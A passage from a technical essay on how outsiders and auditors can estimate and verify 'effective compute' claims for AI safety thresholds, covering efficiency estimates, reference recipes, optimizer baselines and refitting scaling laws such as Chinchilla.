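Suppose now that an outsider does know the raw compute exactly, under a rule everyone accepts. This still does not determine the efficiency multiplier.

Suppose a developer trains the DeepSeek-V3 architecture twice, each time on 2,048 chips for 54 days with 14.8 trillion tokens. In the first run it removes duplicates and low-quality pages and tunes the learning rate carefully, while in the second it uses barely cleaned web text and a poor learning rate. Both methods estimate about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for each run, because neither formula accounts for data quality or training settings.

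In the running example, suppose each run uses 3 × C0, and the poor run ends at a loss of 1.954 while the good one reaches 1.930. On the reference curve, these losses correspond to effective compute of 3.0 × C0 and 5.9 × C0. The multipliers are therefore 1.0 and 2.0, although both runs used the same chips, training time, architecture and number of tokens.

Differences in data can matter much more than this, as the twelvefold gain in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments shows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) also suggests that most of the field's software progress may come from better data. If so, compute providers are least able to observe the largest source of efficiency.

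### Inferring efficiency from public results

Outsiders could try to check a claim by testing the model instead of inspecting its recipe. If a new model performs much better than expected from its raw compute, better methods are the obvious candidate explanation. Researchers estimate the whole field's progress this way. They work out how much of the improvement extra compute explains and attribute the residual to efficiency.

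Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a clear version of the method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then related the score, S, to training compute:

S = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much the score rises when the same recipe gets more compute. The term b stands for the quality of the recipe, so a model with a higher b needs less compute for the same score. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

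To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each point in time, b rose by 0.297 a year:

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, but the estimate ranges from 1, which would mean no efficiency progress, to 50.

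Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 gives a yearly gain of about 4x, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives about 20x. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Each family contains four models, so a dozen models from one company largely determine an estimate for the whole field.

The residual also includes every error in the other quantities. If an outsider's figure for a model's raw compute is twice the true one, the inferred efficiency multiplier is half what it should be. Tuning a model for popular benchmarks, or letting it generate more reasoning before it answers, raises the score and looks like a better training recipe. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because their training compute is hard to interpret, but distillation is now a common way to produce the models people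 use.

The quality of a company's recipes may also be correlated with its compute budget. If the companies with the most compute also have the best researchers, a simple comparison between companies attributes some of the researchers' work to compute, and the estimate of efficiency progress comes out too low. The estimate comes out too high if the best recipes come from companies that are short of chips. Estimating the slope within a single model family, as Ho, Denain and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but Meta's slope may not apply to other companies or to models of a very different size.

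### Trying the method on one developer

An outsider could convert the difference between two public scores into effective compute without using raw compute. With the earlier model's recipe as the baseline, the multiple is e^(ΔS/k), where ΔS is the difference in score.

In the list that Ho, Denain and colleagues published, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 scores 1.40 and its Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67, a difference of 0.27. With the average slope, this means Claude 3 Opus had about 5.0 times the effective compute of Claude 2.0. The multiple is 3.9 with the LLaMA 2 slope and 9.5 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

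Anthropic's first 4x rule was in force when Claude 3 Opus came out. On one of the three slopes, the step from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3 Opus falls just short of 4x, and on another it is more than twice as large. None of the slopes comes from Anthropic's own models. The figures also depend on rounded scores and on benchmarks that Anthropic did not choose.

This is still the most direct check available to someone outside the company. It gives a rough idea of scale, so a multiple of 100x would look very odd, but it cannot show whether the figure was above or below 4x.

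### Estimates for the field from 2024 to 2026

An outsider who distrusts a single model's score can use the average rate of progress instead. For a long time, the standard figure was about 3x a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024. They fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and let the effect of parameters and data grow with the year of publication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

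This estimate is now dated because it concerns pretraining and ends before developers began to rely on reasoning training. A later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher figure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a gain of roughly 16x to 60x a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line through the most compute-efficient models at each point in time.

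"Catch-up" here means how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Followers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, which the first developer could not do, so this rate may be much higher than the rate at which a leading company improves its own recipe.

Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether a few inefficient early models, such as Grok, had driven the result. Someone replied that at capability levels without those models, the trend still implied gains of about 16x to 26x a year. One commenter found such numbers reasonable for the fall in compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but thought they overstated progress in algorithms. The objection seems right to me for a developer's claim, because a policy threshold concerns what a model can do, not how well it scores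 on a familiar test.

Work from 2026 has not narrowed the range. In February, Epoch AI concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, "possibly even ten times or more", but warned that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates range from 3x to 60x a year. That range summarizes existing work, including the 2024 paper and the MIRI analysis.

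A figure from September is much lower. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and they note that a fuller measure would include performance on practical tasks and the effect of scale. They list how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the leading companies among the biggest unknowns that company data could help resolve.

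| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given score, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The same, models with the most efficient recipes | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress including post-training, 2023 to 2025 | No single figure | 16x to 60x |
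| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5x | Not given |

Prices are another public signal, but they mostly reflect the cost of running a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9x to 900x a year in the price of a given capability. One estimate for openly available models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, was 3.2x a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. Developers also overtrain small models to make them cheap to run, so a low price may go with more training compute, where an outsider might infer less.

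### What a range of 3x to 60x allows

Suppose a developer releases a model one year after its reference model and an outsider somehow knows that raw compute rose by exactly 1.2x. The developer says that effective compute rose by less than 4x, so under a rule like Anthropic's old one it did not have to run a full assessment. With yearly efficiency gains of 3x to 60x, the outsider gets:

1.2 × 3 = 3.6

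1.2 × 60 = 72

Effective compute could have grown by anything from 3.6x to 72x. Part of that range is below 4x, so an outsider cannot refute the developer's claim. The claim holds if efficiency grew by less than 3.3x a year. That limit is above the central estimate from 2024 but well below the central estimate of 6x from 2025. At 6x, effective compute would have grown by 7.2x and the developer should have run the assessment.

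An outsider could reasonably say that the claim implies slower progress than the recent average, but the field's average does not determine what one company achieved in one year. The company might have had a disappointing year, or it might have adopted the most important improvements before it trained the reference model. It might also count only pretraining, while the higher estimates include gains from later stages.

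If the models were six months apart, the same yearly rates would give a narrower range of 2.1x to 9.3x, which still includes the 4x line. The example also assumes an exact figure for the growth in raw compute, which outsiders usually don't have for closed models.

### Misstatements that outsiders could still expose

Public evidence is more useful against claims that are wrong by a large margin. The hardware method gives an upper limit on compute, because chips cannot exceed their peak speed. If DeepSeek had claimed to have trained V3 in 300,000 chip-hours, the chips could have performed only about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Neither is enough to train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, so at least one of the published figures would be false.

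A very large rise in raw compute can also contradict a claim of "below 4x". If the estimates for the old and new models could each be wrong by up to a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by up to a factor of four. An apparent rise of 20x would then mean a true rise of at least 5x. Effective compute could have risen by less than 4x only if the new recipe were worse than the old one.

Capability scores can reveal a similar contradiction. In the list by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the score rose from 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5. That corresponds to an increase of about 190x in effective compute, even using the steepest of the three slopes, which gives the smallest multiple. A developer that reported less than 4x for that rise could not be counting all stages of training, though it could still defend the figure as a measure of pretraining alone.

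Very high claims are harder to dismiss. If raw compute grew by 1.2x in a year and a developer reported 1,000x effective compute, the recipe would have to have become more than 800 times as efficient, far beyond even the 60x estimate. An outsider would be right to ask for strong evidence, but couldn't use the past rate to prove the claim false, because progress may have sped up. Anthropic once set a threshold of about 1,000x to detect a year in which progress was much faster than before.

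## Fix the reference recipe

An auditor, unlike an outsider, can run the old recipe again, but only if the developer has kept all of it. The developer also has to say whether "the old recipe" means the one it used at the time or the best version anyone has found since. For the same new model, the two can easily give effective compute figures 40 per cent apart.

### What the developer has to keep

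To train the reference recipe again at a new size, an auditor would need:

- The code in the exact version the developer used, including the parts that load and shuffle the data.
- The training data, with the share of each source and the filters that removed duplicates and poor pages.
- The tokenizer, which is the program that cuts text into tokens.
- The optimizer and its settings, such as batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero).
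- The learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warm-up period and lower it towards the end.
- The rule for splitting compute between parameters and data.
- The rules for changing settings with scale, because a learning rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one.

Even the code that shuffles the data can affect a comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined Sophia, an optimizer whose inventors had reported that it was twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. The inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their data loader did not fully shuffle the text, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. In Wen and colleagues' own setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup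 on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

Data and tokenizer may also affect the shape of the scaling curve and may help explain why Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 when an earlier study found 0.154. In the running example, an exponent of 0.093 instead of 0.15 would raise the new model's effective compute from 5.9 × C0 to about 17 × C0. An auditor therefore can't safely replace missing training data with a public dataset that looks similar.

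The rule for splitting compute between parameters and data is only a line or two of arithmetic, but it can matter more than most components of the model. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow roughly in proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. For 10^22 FLOP, the formulas in Gundlach and colleagues' paper give about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under Chinchilla's.

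If the Chinchilla curve is correct, the older rule uses about 1.2 times the necessary compute at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 times at 10^22 and 18 times at 10^24. An auditor who applied the wrong rule would hardly notice the error in a small test, but would badly misjudge the old recipe at full size. Gundlach and colleagues add that for many models it is unclear which rule the developer followed.

### What a published architecture leaves out

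A published architecture usually gives the number of layers, their width and how they connect, but a training recipe includes much more. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It sorts them into six categories: architecture, data and tokenization, changes to the training process, scaling laws, methods for spreading training over many chips, and techniques that reduce the compute each step needs. The catalogue could not include innovations that companies keep secret, so a closed model's recipe may contain more that nobody outside the company has seen.

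An auditor does not need to preserve everything in the catalogue exactly. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, and several of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the attention calculation to suit a chip's memory. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found that FlashAttention cut the training time of a small model from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. An auditor could replace such parts of an old codebase with modern versions if a short test run gives the same loss as before.

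The other omissions are more serious. Wen and colleagues used Llama 2's architecture in all their experiments, so someone who knew only the architecture could not see the differences they found between optimizers and settings.

### How a weak baseline inflates the gain

Wen and colleagues wanted to explain why nearly all developers kept using AdamW even though many papers had reported optimizers 1.4 to 2 times as fast. They suspected that those papers had compared carefully tuned new optimizers with a carelessly tuned AdamW.

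Several of these papers, for example, used the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as their baseline. When Wen and colleagues changed only the peak learning rate in that recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, training became up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have trained twice as fast as the untuned recipe without being any better than AdamW.

They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter). They measured speedups with the effective compute calculation, using AdamW as the reference and data in place of compute.

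The largest speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was about 1.4x, for models with 0.1 billion parameters, and it fell to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues extended the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon, one of the strongest new optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. For a given model size, however, the best optimizers' gains grew with the amount of data. Whether the gain rises or falls as compute grows can therefore depend on how the developer divides the compute between model size and data.

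Poor tuning can also hide a real gain. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the comparison with different rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to model size. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times.

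The two studies are hard to reconcile fully. Qiu and colleagues used much smaller batches and only one ratio of data to parameters. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and the full check they describe at that size was for AdamW, not Muon. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found nearly identical large-scale exponents for different optimizers, which fits a constant gain better than a shrinking one. For models of about a billion parameters, a cautious auditor would accept any gain from 1.1x to 1.4x, even though both teams published their code and used public data.

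The choice of baseline can make a much larger difference than this. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gained layers during training. It used roughly 20 times less compute than a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to match it on a set of benchmarks. Its advantage was 1.8x over a standard transformer with a recipe fitted for the comparison. The first figure is based on benchmark scores and the second on loss, but much of the gap presumably comes from six years of improvements that the standard transformer already included. A developer can legitimately report either figure if it names the baseline.

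### Two ways to count after retuning

Suppose an auditor retunes the reference recipe in the running example and makes it 1.4 times as efficient at every scale. On this curve, lowering the loss by only about 0.011 to 0.015 is enough to do that. The retuned recipe would need 5.9 × C0 / 1.4, or 4.2 × C0, to match the new model. The new model used 3 × C0, so its efficiency multiplier falls from 2.0 to 1.4.

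The retuned curve also lowers the reference model's effective compute. The developer trained that model with C0, but the retuned recipe could have reached the same loss of 2.00 with 0.71 × C0. If the auditor reads both models off the retuned curve, the new model still has 5.9 times the effective compute of the reference model.

| | Original tuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of the reference model | C0 | 0.71 × C0 |
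| Effective compute of the new model | 5.9 × C0 | 4.2 × C0 |
| New model divided by reference model | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Efficiency multiplier of the new model | 2.0 | 1.4 |

After retuning, a developer could report 4.2x by comparing the new model's effective compute with the reference model's raw compute, or 5.9x by comparing the effective compute of both models. With a slightly larger retuning gain of 1.5, the first method would give 3.9x and the second would still give 5.9x. A rule like Anthropic's former 4x trigger would then require a full assessment only under the second method.

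The ratio of effective compute suits a safety threshold better, because the threshold concerns how far one model has moved beyond another. Using the ratio also prevents a developer from lowering the number by improving a recipe it no longer uses. The efficiency multiplier measures how much of the gain came from new methods. The retuned baseline is fairer for that purpose, because otherwise the developer counts its own earlier mistakes as progress. A company has a reason to leave the baseline weak if it wants to advertise its research, and to strengthen it if it wants to stay below a threshold.

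The ratio stays at 5.9 only if retuning helps equally at every scale. If the old settings were right at C0 but increasingly wrong for larger runs, the retuned recipe might reach 2.00 with C0 and 1.93 with 4.2 × C0. Both methods would then give 4.2x. The developer would have overstated the increase because it extended a curve that bad settings had bent upwards.

### When the gain depends on scale

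Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new recipe needs C / f(C) compute to match the old recipe at C. The usual multiplier is f at one chosen amount of compute.

The scaling laws show when one number is enough. Suppose the two recipes have the same irreducible loss, with exponents a_old and a_new. Setting their losses equal and solving for the gain gives:

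f(C) = k × C^(1 − a_old / a_new)

Here k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. On logarithmic axes, the exponents are the slopes of the two curves, so one multiplier can describe the gap only when the curves are parallel.

To see which case applies, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. The LSTM had an exponent of 0.067 and the modern transformer 0.093. These values make the power of C in the formula 0.28, so the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. They also trained a transformer with four components reverted to their versions from around 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close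 to the modern transformer's, which suggests that most later changes to the transformer shifted the curve without changing its slope.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for 352x and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's splitting rule for 3.7x. Everything else contributes about 2.6x, mostly from mixtures of experts, for which they used an estimate from the literature. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on the amount of compute, make up 88 per cent of the total.

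The total is much less certain than that percentage may suggest. The largest training runs used only around 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate relies on the kind of long extrapolation that Epoch AI objected to. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even if the curves still matched the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range.

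The LSTM may also be a weaker baseline than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues say LSTMs may have "golden" settings that nobody has found, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs. A respected LSTM recipe from 2017 recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but in their own tests on web text, a small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. They omitted dropout, which gave the old architecture a fairer chance but meant they weren't testing the 2017 recipe as published.

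### Why small tests of single changes mislead

Multiplying the gains from individual improvements can overstate their combined gain, so a developer's record of those gains can't reliably replace rerunning the old recipe. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component at a time. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17x, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44x, and moving a normalization step gave 1.87x. The individual estimates for the four components they reverted multiply to 3.55x, but the gain was only 1.33x when they compared the complete old and new transformers.

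The same happened on a larger scale with the LSTM, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7x, compared with the measured 7.9x mentioned earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component works worse among modern parts than in its original setting, so removing improvements one at a time exaggerates the value of each. Their 1.33x figure also depends on the method. It comes from the fitted curves, whereas comparing individual training runs gives 2.7x.

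To see how such gains change with model size, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain from the number of steps that a modified model needed to reach the baseline's final loss. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together gave 3.5x in the smaller model and 1.8x in the larger one. The paper classes these changes as "compute-independent", meaning that they help at every scale, but the gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. For a run of 3 × C0, a developer would get an effective compute of 10.4 × C0 with the smaller model's gain or 5.4 × C0 with the larger model's.

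The paper reports the opposite pattern for two changes to attention that save memory or computation. The gain from multi-query attention rose from 0.67x to 0.93x, and the gain from sparse attention rose from 0.52x to 0.96x. These results are less reliable because both methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model. Under the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps should have a gain of at least 1x. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and 50,000 steps is only about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs.

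More recent work has strengthened the case that some changes alter the slope. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe to each architecture so that shared scaling rules would not favor one of them. Their growing model needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10^21. They project 2.7 times less at 10^25, although that is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run. They think earlier studies of similar models may have missed the effect by not fitting the scaling rules to each architecture. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats many past improvements as scale-dependent and takes this as weak evidence against forecasting future progress from past rates.

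Gains that change with compute are another reason to count from a recent model. The advantage that Chen and colleagues measured grew by about 16 per cent while compute grew twelvefold. At that rate, a gain would rise by about 11 per cent between C0 and 5.9 × C0. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would rise by about 64 per cent over the same range. In comparisons of successive models with similar architectures, baseline tuning is probably a larger source of error than the changing gain.

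### Tests an auditor could run

The first test is to train the preserved recipe at a few small sizes for which the developer still has results, and compare the losses. The auditor should repeat at least one run, because the random starting values and the order of the data change the result slightly. Wen and colleagues ignored improvements of less than 0.003 when they tuned their settings, which suggests what precision is possible. On the running example's curve, a model trained with about one seven-hundredth of C0 has a loss of 2.50, and a difference of 0.003 there corresponds to about 2.5 per cent of the compute.

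A larger mismatch would suggest that the auditor's recipe is missing something, such as a data filter or a code change. A match would show that the auditor has the recipe that produced the developer's small runs, but not that the developer scaled it well. The cost of the reruns depends on how large they have to be.

The auditor should retune the recipe, with a budget fixed in advance, and could use the procedure from Wen and colleagues. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They then identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and retuned only those on larger models. From the results, they predicted the best values for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the one they found through a full search at that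 size.

Some recipes need more tuning than others, so giving both the same number of trial runs may not be fair. In this study, AdamW had four settings that needed adjusting as models grew, while Muon had only the learning rate. The auditor should therefore report which settings were tuned, over what range, and how much the last few trials improved the loss. If the old recipe was still improving when the trials ended, the efficiency multiplier is probably too high.

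Short trials would let an auditor test more settings on the same budget. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each model size and gave each trial 5 per cent of the normal amount of data, so all eight together used less than half the compute of one full run. But Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can change late in training, as the learning rate falls. An auditor could use short trials to rule out bad settings, but should compare the recipes only on finished runs.

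The auditor and the developer also need to agree on what counts as tuning. One rule could be that changing a number, such as the learning rate, leaves the recipe the same, while changing a component, such as the optimizer, creates a new one. This works in most cases, but it would also count changing the split between parameters and data as tuning, and correcting that split can be worth 3.4x at 10^22 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown's allowance for some tuning has the same weakness. The only safe solution is to list in writing, before the tests, what the auditor may change.

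Finally, the auditor should compare the original and retuned recipes at three or more sizes. If retuning gives a gain of about 1.4x at every size, the curves are parallel and the ratio of 5.9 holds. If the gain rises steadily with size, the developer's original curve was probably too flat, and the auditor should replace it before calculating anything else.

### When the old recipe no longer runs

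A developer has little commercial reason to keep an old recipe working. New chips and software may not run the old code, and the company may have to delete some of the data, for instance after a legal dispute. The developer then loses evidence that only it had.

If the developer saved the finished models from its old scaling runs, an auditor can still measure their losses, even on new test data, and redraw the old curve. But without the training data and code, no one can retune the recipe or add a larger run, so the curve keeps whatever tuning errors it had.

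Before the developer replaces its reference recipe, it can train models with the old and new recipes side by side and record how much more efficient the new one is. Suppose the replacement in the running example was 1.5 times as efficient in this test. The new model has an effective compute of 3.9 × C0 measured against the replacement, and multiplying by 1.5 converts this to 5.9 × C0 measured against the old recipe.

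The conversion is exact only if the factor of 1.5 holds at the new model's loss. If the developer measured it on small models and the advantage changed at full size, the correct figure would be different: 4.3 × C0 for an advantage of 1.1x, or 7.8 × C0 for 2x. The developer should therefore run the comparison at several sizes, including the largest feasible one, and keep all the results instead of a single conversion factor. Errors also compound over successive replacements, so five conversions that are each 10 per cent too high make the final figure about 60 per cent too high.

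A new baseline can also change the apparent speed of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. A company that switched from the LSTM baseline to the transformer baseline could report that its algorithmic progress had stopped, although nothing about its models had changed. Readers could recognize this only if the company published figures against both baselines for at least one model.

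## Refit the scaling runs

Once the reference recipe is settled, an auditor should refit its scaling curve from the original records, because two careful people can get quite different curves from the same runs.

### From run records to a curve

The auditor should first ask for a list of every run the developer trained with the reference recipe, including runs that crashed, ended with an odd loss or were left out of the fit. A developer can have good reasons to exclude a run, but it can also try several selections and choose the one whose curve it likes best. The auditor could only detect this from the full list.

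Refitting the scaling runs also requires the compute and final loss of each run. If the developer undercounted the compute of every run by 20 per cent, the mistake would cancel out, because the claimed multiple is a ratio. Errors that vary with model size don't cancel out. For example, embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out changes the slope of the fitted curve. Gundlach and colleagues list this among the reasons OpenAI's 2020 rule for splitting compute turned out to be wrong.

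The losses should come from finished runs and a single evaluation set. According to *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), Choshen and colleagues found in 2024 that several small models can sometimes give a better estimate than one large model, because each loss varies a little by chance. Their estimates also became much more accurate when they included losses from partway through each run. A developer's logs normally contain these losses, so an auditor could use them without training new models.

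A program fits the curve by searching for the values of E, A and a that bring it closest to the measured losses. The usual method takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and scores it with the Huber loss, which squares small differences but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that one bad run can't pull the whole curve towards it. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so researchers start it from many combinations of values and keep the best result. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the search program, the scoring formula and the starting values can each change the fit considerably, so an auditor should vary all three.

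A curve that fits the runs closely may still predict poorly beyond them. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a new formula for the curve, also tests the standard formula on several sets of runs. On two of these sets, the standard curve explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in loss, but its error was three to six times as large far beyond the fitted runs as among them.

The auditor should therefore fit the curve without the largest runs and see how well it predicts them. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page with data from a set of open models, lets readers try this. As they remove the largest of the small runs, the predictions get worse, and then the fit fails altogether.

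After this test, the auditor can extend the curve to the new model's loss and report an interval. A common method is bootstrapping, in which the auditor refits the curve to thousands of random samples of the runs, allowing repeats within each sample. The spread of the results indicates how much the estimate depends on which runs were available. The spread doesn't account for errors from using the wrong formula or stopping the search program too early.

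### Changing one constant, then all of them

In the running example, E = 1.70 and a = 0.15 give a multiple of 5.9. If E alone changes to 1.60, the multiple falls:

(0.40 / 0.33)^(1/0.15) ≈ 3.6

If a alone changes to 0.20, it falls by almost as much:

(0.30 / 0.23)^(1/0.20) ≈ 3.8

Either change would take the model below a 4x trigger, although both measured losses are the same as before.

These calculations exaggerate the problem, because a real refit changes the constants together. Suppose the developer has scaling runs at 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 per cent of C0, and their losses lie exactly on the original curve, from 2.894 down to 2.299. The curve through the reference model would put the smallest run's loss at 3.19 with E = 1.60 and a = 0.15, and at 3.59 with E = 1.70 and a = 0.20. No auditor would accept either curve, because the run's actual loss is 2.894. If a fitting program lowered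 E, it would also lower a and adjust A to stay close to the runs.

The table shows the result of fixing E at three values and fitting the other two constants to the five small runs.

| E | Fitted a | Largest miss on the five runs | Predicted loss at C0 | Compute needed to reach 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.134 | 0.004 | 1.976 | 2.6 × C0 |
| 1.70 | 0.150 | 0 | 2.000 | 5.9 × C0 |
| 1.80 | 0.171 | 0.005 | 2.028 | 27 × C0 |

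All three curves fit the small runs closely. Their largest errors are close to 0.003, a difference that Wen and colleagues ignored when they tuned their settings, so noise in real data might make the curves indistinguishable. Yet the compute amounts in the last column differ by a factor of ten.

The reference model can remove most of this uncertainty. Its measured loss of 2.00 is 0.024 above the first curve's prediction and 0.028 below the third's. If the auditor adds it to the fit, the curve with E = 1.60 misses one of the six runs by 0.02, and the curve with E = 1.80 misses one by more than 0.03. Only curves with E between about 1.68 and 1.72 come within roughly 0.005 of every run, and they give estimates of 5.4 to 6.5 × C0. Allowing for an error of 0.005 in the new model's loss widens this range to about 4.7 to 7.6 × C0. The auditor could then say with some confidence that the new model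 had passed 4x.

Refitting the scaling runs works only if the developer trained the reference model with the same recipe as the small runs. If the developer improved the recipe before training the reference model, that model would lie below the old recipe's true curve. A curve fitted to all six runs would then be too steep, and the effective compute estimate would be too low.

### How outsiders corrected the Chinchilla law

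Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived the Chinchilla rule from more than 400 models that they trained at DeepMind. They analysed the runs in three ways. The third way was to fit the scaling law in its longer form, with one penalty for parameters and one for data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third analysis from outside the company. They worked from a scatter plot in the original paper. Each dot was a training run, with its position showing the compute and model size and its colour showing the loss.

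The PDF of the paper stored the plot as separate shapes. Besiroglu and colleagues converted it to another vector format and read the exact position and colour code of every dot. They used the axis labels to turn positions into FLOP and parameters, and the colour scale to turn colours into losses. This gave them 245 runs.

The colour scale had only 256 shades, so each loss was accurate to about 0.01. In the running example, an error of 0.01 in the new model's loss would put the multiple anywhere from 4.4x to 7.9x. Random errors of this size matter much less over hundreds of runs. But Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post from later the same month, reported mistakes in the extraction, so the replication needed checking too.

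Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs that had very little data for their size and that the formula fitted badly, then refitted the law to the other 240. Their constants differed clearly from the published ones. The last two rows of the table show what the differences mean for effective compute. With the best split of compute, the exponent of the simpler curve is a = αβ / (α + β). The final row shows the result of applying each curve to the example's two losses, 2.00 and 1.93.

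| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Exponent a | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
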